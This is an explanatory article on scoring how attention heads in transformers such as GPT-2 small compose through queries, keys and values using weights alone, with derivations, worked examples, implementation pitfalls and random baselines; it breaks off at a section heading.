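# Scoring how attention heads influence one another from transformer weights alone

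## How can one attention head affect another?

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, small units that move information from one position in the text to another. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and don't affect each other. A head can affect heads in later layers because it adds its output to a vector that they all take as input. Each head reads from this vector and writes to it through matrices that stay fixed after training. Anyone with the weights can therefore estimate how strongly an earlier head could affect a later one by multiplying a matrix from each, without running the model on any text.

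*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) proposed such an estimate, the composition score, which divides the size of the product by the sizes of the two matrices. The paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computation a network performs from its internals. We will call the earlier head the writer and the later head, which may take in the writer's output, the reader.

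### The residual stream

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model keeps a vector of d numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Much of this research uses GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has d = 768 and 12 layers of 12 heads each. The label L4H11 means head 11 of layer 4, counting both from zero.

The stream is a running sum. At position i it starts as a vector for the token plus, in GPT-2, a vector for the position, and every component then adds its own output:

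    x_i = token vector + position vector + outputs of all earlier components at position i

The components are the attention heads and the MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, blocks of neurons that work on each position separately). Components only add to the sum, so what a head in layer 0 writes is still there when layer 11 reads it. A head can therefore directly influence another head many layers later, unless a component in between writes the negative of what the first head wrote. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that a few heads and neurons do this.

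Before a head uses the stream, the model applies layer normalisation, which subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its spread, and then applies a learned scaling and shift. Elhage and colleagues show that everything except the division can be folded into the neighbouring weights. The division only multiplies the whole vector by one number, so the algebra that follows leaves it out.

### What a single head computes

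A head has four matrices. In GPT-2 small a head works internally with vectors of width d_head = 64, so W_Q, W_K and W_V each have 64 rows and 768 columns, and W_O has 768 rows and 64 columns. The head uses them in this order:

1. At each position i it computes a query W_Q x_i, a key W_K x_i and a value W_V x_i, each of width 64.
2. For a position i and an earlier (or the same) position j, it takes the dot product of the query at i and the key at j and divides by √64 = 8. The result is the attention score.
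3. A function named softmax turns the scores for position i into positive weights A_ij that sum to one. These weights are the head's attention pattern.
4. The head averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by W_O, and adds the result to the stream at position i.

The dot product in step 2 is (W_Q x_i)ᵀ(W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j, so the query and key matrices matter only through their product, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K. Similarly, the head's output at position i is Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j, so W_OV = W_O W_V determines everything the head does to a vector once the attention weights A_ij are fixed. Both products are 768 by 768. Looking at the four small matrices separately would mislead, because rotating the 64 internal coordinates of the queries and keys together can change every entry of W_Q and W_K while leaving W_QK, W_OV, and the head's behavior the same.

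Of the two products, W_QK determines where a head attends, and W_OV determines what it moves from there. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation with a thought experiment for models without MLPs, in which the model is run once to record every attention pattern, then run again with those patterns held fixed. In the second run, the output is a linear function of the input tokens.

W_QK and W_OV are large matrices, but each passes through a bottleneck of width 64, so its rank is at most 64. A head can therefore write to a subspace of at most 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions, and its queries, keys and values can each read from at most 64. One head may read nothing that another writes, if the directions it reads are all perpendicular to those the other writes. But at most 12 heads can write to mutually perpendicular 64-dimensional subspaces, and GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so some overlap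 is unavoidable. A small overlap between what one head writes and what another reads therefore proves nothing by itself.

### Measuring a matrix

Measuring overlap takes two pieces of linear algebra. The first is the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, or the matrix's length if its entries are treated as one long vector. For the matrix M with rows (0, 4) and (3, 0), it is √(16 + 9) = 5. If M receives random inputs that favour no direction and have variance one in each coordinate, the average squared length of its output is the squared Frobenius norm, here 25. The norm is therefore a natural summary of a matrix's strength when one knows nothing about the inputs. A trained model's stream does favour some directions, which is one reason to treat the summary with care.

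The singular value decomposition breaks a matrix into channels. Each channel has an input direction, an output direction and a gain, which is the factor by which the matrix stretches a vector along the input direction. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. The same M sends (0, 1) to (4, 0), a channel with gain 4, and (1, 0) to (0, 3), a channel with gain 3. The squared gains sum to 25 again, so the Frobenius norm measures all the gains together. A head's W_OV has at most 64 channels with a gain above zero.

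The product of two heads' matrices depends on how well the writer's output directions line up with the reader's input directions. Suppose the writer has a single output direction, (1, 0), and the reader has a single input direction, (0, 1). The product is then zero, and the reader receives nothing the writer adds to the stream. If the reader's input direction is (1, 0) instead, it receives everything the writer adds. Real heads have dozens of channels at intermediate angles, with unequal gains, and the norm of the product combines all the partial matches.

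### Three ways in

A reader head computes its queries, keys and values from the residual stream, so a writer head's output can enter through any of the three. Elhage and colleagues call these cases Q-composition, K-composition and V-composition. Multiplying out the reader's attention score gives the terms for the first two, and *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) does this expansion in full.

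Split the stream at each position into the writer's output and everything else, x_i = b_i + o_i, where o_i is what the writer added at position i. By step 4 above, o_i = W_OVʷ u_i, with u_i the weighted average of the stream vectors that the writer attended to, and the superscripts ʷ and ʳ marking writer and reader. Now put the split into the reader's attention score, leaving off the constant 8. The score multiplies the vector at i by the vector at j, so it expands like (a + b)(c + d):

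    x_iᵀ W_QKʳ x_j  =  b_iᵀ W_QKʳ b_j
                     + b_iᵀ W_QKʳ W_OVʷ u_j
                     + u_iᵀ (W_OVʷ)ᵀ W_QKʳ b_j
                     + u_iᵀ (W_OVʷ)ᵀ W_QKʳ W_OVʷ u_j

The first line doesn't involve the writer. In the second line, the writer's output is at position j, which the reader may attend to, so it enters through the reader's keys. The matrix in the middle, W_QKʳ W_OVʷ, is the one for K-composition. In the third line, the writer's output is at position i, where the reader forms its query. Transposing that line gives b_jᵀ (W_QKʳ)ᵀ W_OVʷ u_i, so the matrix for Q-composition is (W_QKʳ)ᵀ W_OVʷ. The two matrices differ only in the transpose of W_QKʳ, because the keys use one side of W_QK and the queries use the other.

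In the fourth line, the writer enters on both sides. The matrix in this term contains both of the one-sided products, so it is zero if either of them is zero, and Wang concludes that the term needs no separate score. He also checked the term's size for all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head in GPT-2 small. After he normalised each product by the norms of its factors, the both-sides value was never more than 0.35 times the smaller of the two one-sided values. This result is only about the weights, so the term could still be large on a given text. If the writer's output doubles in size while the rest of the stream stays the same, the second and third lines double and the fourth quadruples.

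V-composition does not appear in the attention score at all. It concerns what the reader moves. The reader's output at position i is Σ_j A_ijʳ W_OVʳ x_j, and the part of x_j that came from the writer is Σ_k A_jkʷ W_OVʷ y_k, where y_k is the stream as the writer read it. Substituting the second into the first gives

    Σ_k (AʳAʷ)_ik  W_OVʳ W_OVʷ  y_k

which has exactly the form of a single head's output. It has one attention pattern, the product of the two patterns, and one output-value matrix, W_OVʳ W_OVʷ. Elhage and colleagues therefore describe the pair as a virtual attention head. If both heads attend to the token just before the current one, for instance, the virtual head attends two tokens back. They suggest that this may be why they often saw heads that attend one token back and did not see heads that attend two back, though they offer it as a guess. Virtual heads are also numerous: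 the count for pairs grows with the square of the number of layers, and for triples with the cube.

With Q- and K-composition, the two heads cannot be merged this way, because the writer's output changes the reader's attention scores. The softmax turns those scores into a new attention pattern, which applies to everything the reader moves, including information that did not come from the writer. If we hold the reader's attention pattern fixed and change the writer's output, any effect through queries or keys disappears, while the effect through values remains.

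### Ablation

Researchers test whether a head matters to a model's behaviour by removing its output, which is called ablation, and measuring how the behaviour changes. The two common forms are zero ablation, which sets the output to zero, and mean ablation, which fixes it at its average. Suppose a head adds 12 along some direction when a name has occurred before and 8 when it has not, for an average of 10. Mean ablation removes only the difference between 12 and 8. Zero ablation also removes the constant 10, which later components may rely on.

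Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found zero ablation noisy in practice and preferred mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over a set of texts. The choice of texts matters because the average keeps whatever information they have in common.

### Induction heads

Researchers often test scores of this kind on two circuits, which are sets of components that together perform a task. The simpler circuit completes repeated sequences. If a text contains "red fox" and later "red", an induction head raises the probability that "fox" comes next. The induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

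At the position of "fox", the previous-token head attends to the first "red" and writes information about it into the stream. The induction head then forms a query from the second "red". This query matches the key at "fox", which now carries information about "red", so the induction head attends to "fox". Its W_OV then copies "fox" towards the output. This is the second line of the expansion above, where i is the position of the second "red", j is the position of "fox", and u_j is roughly the vector for the first "red". A previous-token head that feeds an induction head is the standard example of K-composition.

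*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by behaviour alone. On a repeated random sequence of tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must make that token more likely (copying). This definition is useful for testing a score based on weights, because one can identify the induction heads by running the model, then check separately whether the weights link them to a previous-token head.

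An induction head can also be built without K-composition. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2 that works through queries. An earlier head attends from the second "red" to the first and copies the first one's position into the stream at the second. The induction head's query shifts that position forward by one, so the head attends to "fox". *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) compares the two designs and calls the earlier head in the second design a duplicate-token head. This mechanism requires position vectors in the stream, which GPT-2 has and many newer models do not. A search that covered only K-composition could miss induction heads of this type.

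Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, identify another set of induction heads, which copy whole words or concepts rather than single tokens. When they ablated the token-level heads, models paraphrased passages they would otherwise have copied word for word.

### The IOI circuit

The second test case comes from Wang and colleagues, who traced how GPT-2 small handles indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), for example, still uses the task as a testbed.

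The circuit finds the name that occurs twice and steers attention away from it. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads there attend to "went", the word after the first "John", with the help of previous-token heads. Both groups write information about the position of the first "John". At the final word, "to", S-inhibition heads (S for subject) read that information from the second "John" and use it to alter the queries of the name-mover heads. Name-mover heads, also at "to", attend to names in the sentence and copy them. The altered queries make these heads attend mostly to "Mary".

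| Writer | Reader | Enters through | At the position of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token: L2H2, L4H11 | Induction: L5H5, L6H9 | keys | "went" |
| Duplicate-token: L0H1, L3H0 | S-inhibition: L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | values, mainly | second "John" |
| Induction: L5H5, L6H9 | S-inhibition (same four) | values, mainly | second "John" |
| S-inhibition (same four) | Name-mover: L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | queries | final "to" |

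All three kinds of composition occur in one small circuit, which is much of its appeal as a test. Through the value links, the duplicate-token and induction heads mostly pass on a name's position rather than the name itself. When Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which the first "John" stood elsewhere, the drop in the model's preference for "Mary" was at least 88% as large as when they replaced the S-inhibition heads' own outputs. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. The researchers also looked for heads that feed the induction heads' queries, the second mechanism described above, and found no significant effect on this task.

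The evidence for these links comes from path patching. The model runs on an IOI sentence, but one head's output is replaced with what it would have written for a sentence with three unrelated names. The replacement applies only along the direct path from that head to a particular input of another head, such as its queries. If the model's preference for "Mary" drops, the link matters. A "direct" path here excludes other attention heads but can pass through MLPs. The product of two heads' matrices covers only the path through the residual stream that skips the MLPs, so part of the strength of a real link in the table could come from MLP paths that the product leaves out.

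The circuit is a good but imperfect reference for checking scores. Its 26 heads, run with everything else ablated, reproduce 87% of the full model's preference for the right name. But when Wang and colleagues ablated all three name-movers in the whole model, the preference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named backup name-movers, compensated. So a head may have strong links and a clear role and still look dispensable under ablation.

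### Why score from weights at all

Tracing the IOI circuit required a task chosen in advance, 15 sentence templates, a matching set of sentences without the crucial information, and a new round of patching for each group of heads, and the result covers only one behaviour. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head. With three kinds of composition, that makes 28,512 possible links, and the table above contains a few dozen of them. The role of the other links on untested texts is unknown.

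A score from weights needs no prompts and covers all of those links. It is also fast to compute. Wang scored all of GPT-2 small, including its neurons, in 15 seconds on a consumer graphics card, and a model with 6.9 billion parameters in 11 minutes. But Wang stresses that the scores describe the connections the weights allow, not the information that passes through them on any particular text.

Weights can also provide an independent check on a circuit found by running the model. Wang and colleagues wanted to use the parameters to confirm that the induction heads in the IOI circuit copy and that their keys depend on the previous-token heads, but they did not have time.

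## How is the composition score computed?

Elhage and colleagues turn the matrix product for each kind of composition into a single number by taking its Frobenius norm, written ‖·‖ here, and dividing by the norms of the two matrices that went into it:

    C_Q = ‖(W_QKʳ)ᵀ W_OVʷ‖ / (‖W_QKʳ‖ · ‖W_OVʷ‖)
    C_K = ‖W_QKʳ W_OVʷ‖ / (‖W_QKʳ‖ · ‖W_OVʷ‖)
    C_V = ‖W_OVʳ W_OVʷ‖ / (‖W_OVʳ‖ · ‖W_OVʷ‖)

The writer's matrix is W_OV in all three lines, and only the reader's matrix changes. If R stands for the reader's matrix and W for the writer's, the three lines become one:

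    C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ · ‖W‖)

Without the division, a head with large weights would get a high score with almost every other head. Wang, who calls C the coupling coefficient, applies the same formula to neurons. Each neuron has one input direction and one output direction, so for two neurons C is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the first neuron's output direction and the second's input direction.

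### A weighted average of squared cosines

For two heads, C combines many angles, and Wang proves how. Write the reader's input directions as v_k, its output directions as u_k and its gains as σ_k. Write the writer's input directions as b_ℓ, its output directions as a_ℓ and its gains as s_ℓ. Each matrix is the sum of its channels:

    R = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ          W = Σ_ℓ s_ℓ a_ℓ b_ℓᵀ

Multiplying the two sums pairs every reader channel with every writer channel. The factor in the middle of each pair is v_kᵀ a_ℓ. Both vectors have length one, so this factor is the cosine of the angle θ_kℓ between them:

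    RW = Σ_k,ℓ σ_k s_ℓ cos θ_kℓ · u_k b_ℓᵀ

Each u_k b_ℓᵀ is a matrix with norm one. If we list the entries of these matrices as long vectors, any two of them are perpendicular, because the u_k are perpendicular to one another and so are the b_ℓ. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared norm of the sum is then the sum of the squared coefficients:

    ‖RW‖² = Σ_k,ℓ σ_k² s_ℓ² cos² θ_kℓ

The squared norms of R and W are the sums of their squared gains, so dividing by them gives

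    C² = Σ_k,ℓ p_k q_ℓ cos² θ_kℓ,   with p_k = σ_k² / Σσ² and q_ℓ = s_ℓ² / Σs²

Here p_k is the share of the reader's total squared gain that belongs to its input direction k, and q_ℓ is the same share for the writer's output direction ℓ. Each set of shares sums to one. C² is therefore a weighted average of the squared cosines between the reader's input directions and the writer's output directions, with more weight on directions that have more gain. For one pair of heads in GPT-2 small, the average covers up to 64 × 64 = 4,096 squared cosines.

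A stream with d = 4 is small enough to work through by hand. Call its four perpendicular directions e1 to e4. Suppose the writer writes e1 with gain 3 and e2 with gain 1. The squared gains are 9 and 1, so the shares are 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose the reader's keys read e1 with gain 1 and e3 with gain 2, which gives shares of 0.2 and 0.8. The two heads have only e1 in common. That cosine is 1 and the other three are 0, so

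    C² = 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18   and   C = 0.42

The definition gives the same result. The product RW has one channel, with gain 1 × 3 = 3. The two norms are √5 and √10, so the score is 3/(√5 × √10) = 3/√50 ≈ 0.42.

If we swap the reader's gains, so that it reads e1 with gain 2 and e3 with gain 1, its shares become 0.8 and 0.2. C² rises to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and C rises to 0.85. The score doubles although both heads use the same directions as before. Any measure that compares only the two subspaces would give both readers the same value.

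### The ends of the scale

C is 0 when every direction the reader reads is perpendicular to every direction the writer writes, because RW is then zero. The average can reach 1 only if every cosine that carries weight is 1 or −1. A reader with two input directions can't meet this condition, because the two are perpendicular to each other and can't both line up with the same output direction. So C is 1 only if both matrices have a single channel and the two directions coincide, up to sign.

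Real heads have dozens of channels, so C cannot reach 1 for them. If two heads the size of GPT-2 small's share the same 64 directions, all with equal gains, each of the 64 matching pairs has weight 1/64 × 1/64. C² is then 1/64 and C is only 0.125, even though the reader takes in everything the writer adds. Two heads with one channel each score 0.5 when their directions are 60 degrees apart. C therefore rises when the gains are more concentrated as well as when the directions are more closely aligned, so it is not the percentage of the writer's output that the reader takes in.

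Other denominators would avoid this. One option is to compare RᵀR and WWᵀ, which hold the directions and squared gains on the two sides that meet in the stream, and divide by the norms of these two matrices. A perfect match would then always get the maximum. Wang rejects this option because two identity matrices would also get the maximum, although they pass every direction of the stream equally and he wants a link to mean selective alignment. With his denominator, the identity pair's C² is 1/d, exactly the average for randomly oriented heads. His argument is good for the identity pair but weaker for the 64-channel pair, which does single out 64 of 768 directions and still gets a number that looks low.

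*formalizing composition*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, starts from the opposite requirement, that the score should be 1 exactly when the reader ignores none of the writer's nonzero outputs. Almost any pair of heads in GPT-2 small would then score 1. The writer's outputs fill a 64-dimensional subspace and the vectors the reader ignores fill a 704-dimensional one, and in a 768-dimensional space, two subspaces of these sizes normally share only the zero vector. The post concludes that a usable score must account for angles and gains.

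The post also describes a tighter denominator, due to Nick Turner and Jack Strand. It is computed by multiplying the two heads' largest gains together, then their second largest, and so on, and taking the square root of the sum of the squared products. The norm of RW can't exceed this number, and equals it when the two heads have the same directions in the same order of importance. In the example with d = 4, the ordered gains are 3 and 1 for the writer and 2 and 1 for the reader, so the denominator is √(36 + 1) = 6.08. The two scores rise from 0.42 and 0.85 to 0.49 and 0.99, and the pair with 64 equal channels gets 1.

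### Changes that leave the score alone

C depends only on the reader's input directions, the writer's output directions and both sets of gain shares.

Multiplying either matrix by a nonzero constant scales the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so C stays the same. A writer that adds very little to the stream can therefore score as high as one that adds a lot. The constant can also be negative, so C doesn't distinguish a writer that raises the reader's attention to a token from one that lowers it by the same amount.

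C depends on a head only through W_QK and W_OV, so it doesn't change if we rotate the head's 64 internal coordinates or apply any other invertible linear map to them. For example, if we multiply W_V by an invertible 64 by 64 matrix and W_O by its inverse, the two cancel in W_O W_V.

The formula doesn't include the writer's input directions b_ℓ or the reader's output directions u_k, so rotating either set leaves C unchanged. C therefore measures how well the reader takes in the writer's output, regardless of what the writer read to produce it. For K-composition, the u_k are the reader's query directions, so two readers whose keys take in the writer's output equally well get the same C_K even if those keys match completely different queries.

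Rotating the whole stream, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, changes neither the model's behaviour nor C. Rotating only the writer's output directions changes C, because it changes the angles between them and the reader's input directions.

### Why C_K uses W_QK and not W_K

W_K alone is not enough to measure K-composition, because a key affects attention only through its dot product with a query, and the queries may always be zero in some of the key's coordinates. Suppose a head has two internal coordinates. Its first key coordinate is 5 times the stream's e1 component, and its second is the e2 component. Its first query coordinate is always zero, and its second is the e3 component. The attention score is then the e3 component at the querying position times the e2 component at the position attended to, so whatever a writer puts along e1 has no effect on the score,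 even though W_K weights e1 more heavily than e2.

A writer that writes only e1 should therefore get a C_K of zero. It does when R = W_QK, because the only channel of W_QK reads e2. With R = W_K, the score would be 5/√26 = 0.98. More generally, Wang explains that the gains of W_QK already include how strongly the queries respond to each key direction, so a key direction that no query matches has a gain near zero and adds almost nothing to C.

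W_K alone also depends on an arbitrary choice. Doubling W_K and halving W_Q leaves every attention score the same. Doing this to only one of the two internal coordinates changes how W_K's squared gain is divided among directions, but it doesn't change W_QK or anything the head does.

### A faster way to the same number

Computing each score in GPT-2 small directly from the definition requires multiplying two 768 by 768 matrices, which takes 768³, or about 450 million, multiplications. Wang derives a shortcut that gives exactly the same number from matrices only d_head wide. It uses the trace, written tr, which is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The squared norm of any matrix M equals tr(MᵀM), and a trace doesn't change when the first factor of a product moves to the end.

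For K-composition, the steps are:

1. For each head, compute and store four 64 by 64 matrices: g_Q = W_Q W_Qᵀ, g_K = W_K W_Kᵀ, g_V = W_V W_Vᵀ and g_O = W_Oᵀ W_O.
2. For each head, compute the squared norms for the denominator from these: ‖W_QK‖² = tr(g_Q g_K) and ‖W_OV‖² = tr(g_O g_V).
3. For each pair, multiply the reader's key matrix by the writer's output matrix: X = W_Kʳ W_Oʷ. The result is 64 by 64. This is the only step in the work on a pair that involves the width of the stream.
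4. Compute the squared numerator, tr(Xᵀ g_Qʳ X g_Vʷ).
5. Divide by the two squared norms and take the square root.

Step 4 follows from writing out the product. The four factors of W_QKʳ W_OVʷ are (W_Qʳ)ᵀ W_Kʳ W_Oʷ W_Vʷ, and the middle two are X. Leaving off the superscripts, the squared norm is

    ‖W_Qᵀ X W_V‖² = tr(W_Vᵀ Xᵀ W_Q W_Qᵀ X W_V) = tr(Xᵀ g_Q X g_V)

In the last step, W_Vᵀ moves from the front to the end, where it joins W_V to form g_V.

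The other two scores use the same steps with different reader matrices, as this listing shows:

    for each head h:
        gQ[h] = W_Q W_Qᵀ ;  gK[h] = W_K W_Kᵀ
        gV[h] = W_V W_Vᵀ ;  gO[h] = W_Oᵀ W_O
        nQK[h] = tr(gQ[h] gK[h])
        nOV[h] = tr(gO[h] gV[h])

    for each writer w and reader r in a later layer:
        for (F, g, n) in:
            K: (W_K[r], gQ[r], nQK[r])
            Q: (W_Q[r], gK[r], nQK[r])
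            V: (W_V[r], gO[r], nOV[r])
        do:
            X = F · W_O[w]
            C = sqrt( tr(Xᵀ g X gV[w]) / (n · nOV[w]) )

The line for K contains gQ, and the line for Q contains gK. This swap is correct because the queries determine how much each key direction counts, and the keys determine how much each query direction counts.

For each pair, the product in step 3 now takes the most computation, with d × d_head² multiplications instead of d³. In GPT-2 small, that is about 3.1 million instead of 450 million, or 144 times fewer. In Pythia-6.9B, an openly available model with a stream of width 4,096 and heads of width 128, it is 1,024 times fewer. The total falls by less because the small products in step 4 also take time. By Wang's rounded figures, the three kinds of composition together need about 2 × 10¹¹ operations instead of 10¹³ in GPT-2 small, and about 2 × 10¹⁴ instead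 of 10¹⁷ in Pythia-6.9B.

Storing W_QK and W_OV in full for each of Pythia-6.9B's 1,024 heads would take 137 gigabytes, but Wang's graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory. The factored version needs a few gigabytes. On that card, computing all three tables of head-to-head scores took 0.1 seconds for GPT-2 small and 14 seconds for Pythia-6.9B.

### Errors that go unnoticed

A faster formula is also easier to get wrong, and Elhage and colleagues made a mistake with theirs in the original paper. Their software stored matrices as chains of small factors and reordered the chains for speed. This reordering is safe for computing traces or nonzero eigenvalues, which are the same for AB and BA, but it can change the norm. For example, if A has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and B has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1), then AB has norm 1 and BA is zero.

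The software applied the reordering inside the norm. It computed the norm of a reordered chain such as W_K W_O W_V W_Qᵀ instead of the norm of W_Qᵀ W_K W_O W_V, where W_Q and W_K belong to the reader and W_O and W_V to the writer. The reordering puts W_V next to W_Qᵀ, so the result also depends on whether the directions the writer reads match the reader's query directions, which C should ignore. An induction head and its previous-token head match in this way, because the query from the second "red" has to match what the previous-token head copied from the first. The faulty number was therefore especially high for these pairs and filtered out other kinds of composition. The authors later published a correction with a new version of the one affected diagram. Wang's shortcut also moves a factor, but inside tr(MᵀM), where the move is valid.

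A misplaced transpose is just as easy to miss, because W_QK, W_OV and their transposes are all 768 by 768 and a program will multiply them in any combination without an error. If the transpose in C_Q is missing, the program computes C_K and labels it C_Q. If W_OV is transposed by mistake, the score compares the reader with what the writer reads instead of what it writes.

This mistake is more likely in software because many libraries store the stream as row vectors and multiply by weights on the right. The *transformer_lens.components* documentation page for TransformerLens, an open-source interpretability library, notes that the library therefore forms its output-value matrix in the order W_V, W_O. That matrix is the transpose of W_OV as written here, but the library's query-key matrix is the same as W_QK here. Copying the 2021 formulas into code and using the library's matrices will give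 wrong scores for queries and keys. Wang's code converts the matrices once, when it loads the model, and checks the results against the library's own.

The library's function for the score handles this correctly. According to TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*, a listing of the source code, the function puts the writer's matrix on the left and multiplies it by the reader's QK for Q-composition, by the transpose of QK for K-composition, and by OV for V-composition. The 2021 formulas instead use the transpose for Q-composition. Both are right because each of the library's products is the transpose of the corresponding product above, and transposing a matrix doesn't change its norm.

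The function returns a table with an entry for every ordered pair of heads and sets the entry to zero unless the reader is in a later layer than the writer. For GPT-2 small, the table has 20,736 entries per kind of composition, but only 9,504 of them are scores. Including the other entries, which are all zero, in an average would more than halve the mean.

TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.FactoredMatrix* documents the class that holds these products as pairs of thin matrices. The class computes eigenvalues from the reversed product BA, which is valid, and computes the norm from the gains, which avoids the 2021 error. It can also drop a matrix's outer set of directions without changing the norm of the product. For K-composition, this leaves a 64 by 768 matrix for the writer and a 768 by 64 matrix for the reader. Their product is a 64 by 64 table of the terms σ_k s_ℓ cos θ_kℓ from the proof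 above, so it shows which directions produce a high score.

A small test case with a known answer catches all the transposition errors described here. Let the writer read e4 and write e1, and let the reader's queries read e2 and its keys e1, all with gain 1. In the notation used here, W_OV has a single 1 in row 1, column 4, and W_QK has a single 1 in row 2, column 1. The correct scores are C_K = 1 and C_Q = 0. The two values swap if the code confuses queries with keys, and both are zero if it transposes W_OV.

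## What score would two unrelated heads get?

Two heads in GPT-2 small whose directions are unrelated would get a composition score of about 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1. A perfect match between two heads with 64 equal channels scores only 0.125. To judge whether a score of 0.04 is high or low, one needs to know what unrelated heads score on average and how much their scores vary by chance.

Elhage and colleagues corrected for the average by computing the typical score for random matrices of the same shapes as the heads' matrices and subtracting it from each score. They remark that most heads compose much less than random matrices do, but their software error distorted the diagram this remark accompanies, so it may not hold for the correct scores. The corrected diagram shows more composition than the original, with two of the induction heads in their two-layer model also taking in the output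 of a head that attends to the last several tokens.

Subtracting the average from a score shows whether it is above or below, but judging whether the gap is larger than chance would produce also requires the spread. Wang derives exact formulas for both the average and the spread.

### The average is 1/d

We define two unrelated heads by starting with a trained writer and a trained reader, keeping all their gains, and rotating the writer's output directions to a random orientation in the stream, with every orientation equally likely. Both heads are then as strong and as concentrated as before, but any match between their directions is due to chance.

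The average of C² over all such rotations follows from the formula C² = Σ p_k q_ℓ cos² θ_kℓ, where p_k and q_ℓ are the two heads' shares of squared gain:

1. After the rotation, each output direction a_ℓ is equally likely to point anywhere.
2. It still has length one, so its squared components along any d perpendicular directions sum to 1.
3. The rotation favours none of those d directions, so each squared component is 1/d on average.
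4. The reader's input direction v_k can serve as one of the d directions. The squared component along it is cos² θ_kℓ, which therefore averages 1/d for every k and ℓ.
5. The shares p_k q_ℓ sum to one, so the weighted average of these terms is also 1/d on average.

The output directions rotate together and are not independent of one another, but this doesn't matter for the average of a sum. The gains have dropped out entirely. Whether a head has one channel or 64, and however unequal they are, the mean of C² is

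    E[C²] = 1/d

For GPT-2 small, the average of C² is 1/768, or about 0.0013, and its square root is 0.036. The 1/768 is exact, but 0.036 only approximates the average of C, because the average of a square root is lower than the square root of the average. The difference is negligible for two heads with dozens of channels each. For two single-channel components, such as neurons, the average of C is about 0.029.

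The 2021 baseline has almost the same centre. If the entries of the random matrices are independent and normally distributed, every rotation of a matrix is as likely as the original, so the mean of C² is again 1/d.

Because the chance level depends on d, raw scores from models of different widths are not comparable. In Pythia-6.9B, with d = 4,096, the chance level is 0.016, so a score of 0.03 is nearly twice chance there but below chance in GPT-2 small.

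### How much chance scores vary

The gains matter again for the spread. Let P_R be the sum of the reader's squared shares, Σ p_k², and P_W the sum of the writer's, Σ q_ℓ². Either sum is 1 if a single channel has all the gain, and 1/n if n channels have equal gains, so it measures how concentrated the gains are. Wang gives the variance in terms of traces. In terms of shares it becomes

    Var[C²] = 2 / ((d − 1)(d + 2)) · (P_R − 1/d) · (P_W − 1/d)

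If a matrix has equal gains along all d directions, P = 1/d and the variance is zero, as it should be, because rotating the matrix doesn't change the score. The score of two single-channel components varies a great deal because it depends on only one angle. With d = 768, the standard deviation of C² for such a pair is 0.0018, larger than the average of 0.0013. For two heads with 64 equal channels each, it is 0.000026, only 2% of the average, because the variations in 4,096 squared cosines mostly cancel out.

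Two unrelated heads of that second kind will therefore nearly always score between 0.035 and 0.037. A score of 0.041 is 0.005 above the middle of that range, which is far more than chance would produce. For two neurons, a gap of 0.005 could easily be chance, since about one random pair in twenty scores above 0.07.

The z-score expresses the gap in standard deviations:

    z = (C² − 1/d) / √Var[C²]

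The score is 0 when two heads match as well as expected by chance, positive when they match better, and negative when they match worse.

The variance formula implies that z also has a ceiling, √((d − 1)(d + 2)/2), which is 543 in GPT-2 small. A pair reaches it when the reader's input directions and gain shares match the writer's output directions and gain shares. A perfect match has a C of 1 if each head has a single channel and 0.125 if each has 64 equal channels, but z is 543 in both cases. So z corrects for the way C penalises heads with many channels. It doesn't make models of different widths comparable, because the ceiling depends on d and is 2,897 in Pythia-6.9B.

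### The small example again

In the earlier example with d = 4, the writer's shares were 0.9 and 0.1, the reader's were 0.2 and 0.8, and the two heads had one direction in common, which gave C² = 0.18 and C = 0.42. At this width, two unrelated heads would get C² = 0.25, or C = 0.5, so the example's score is slightly below chance, even though it looks respectable.

For the spread, P_R = 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68 and P_W = 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The factor in front is 2/(3 × 6) = 1/9, so

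    Var[C²] = 1/9 × (0.68 − 0.25) × (0.82 − 0.25) = 0.027

and the standard deviation is 0.165. The z-score is (0.18 − 0.25)/0.165 = −0.4. Swapping the reader's gains raises C² to 0.72 and leaves P_R as it was, so z becomes (0.72 − 0.25)/0.165 = +2.8.

The table for the normal distribution doesn't apply at this width, so it can't be used to conclude that luck would produce a score of 2.8 about once in 400 tries. Unlike a normally distributed score, z has limits here. C² can't fall below 0, so z can't fall below −1.5, and no rotation of this writer can raise C² above 0.74, so z can't rise above 3.0.

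For heads of realistic size, the normal table gives a fair estimate of how often unrelated heads would reach a given z-score. Wang took one pair in GPT-2 small, with L4H7 as writer and L8H10 as reader, and rotated the writer at random 4,000 times. The resulting z-scores formed a nearly symmetric bell shape with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 1.00. The trained pair scored +15.7. A pair with no overlap would score −36, so heads can score well below chance. Neuron pairs can't, because even two perpendicular neurons have a z of only −0.7.

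### Dividing by the best possible match

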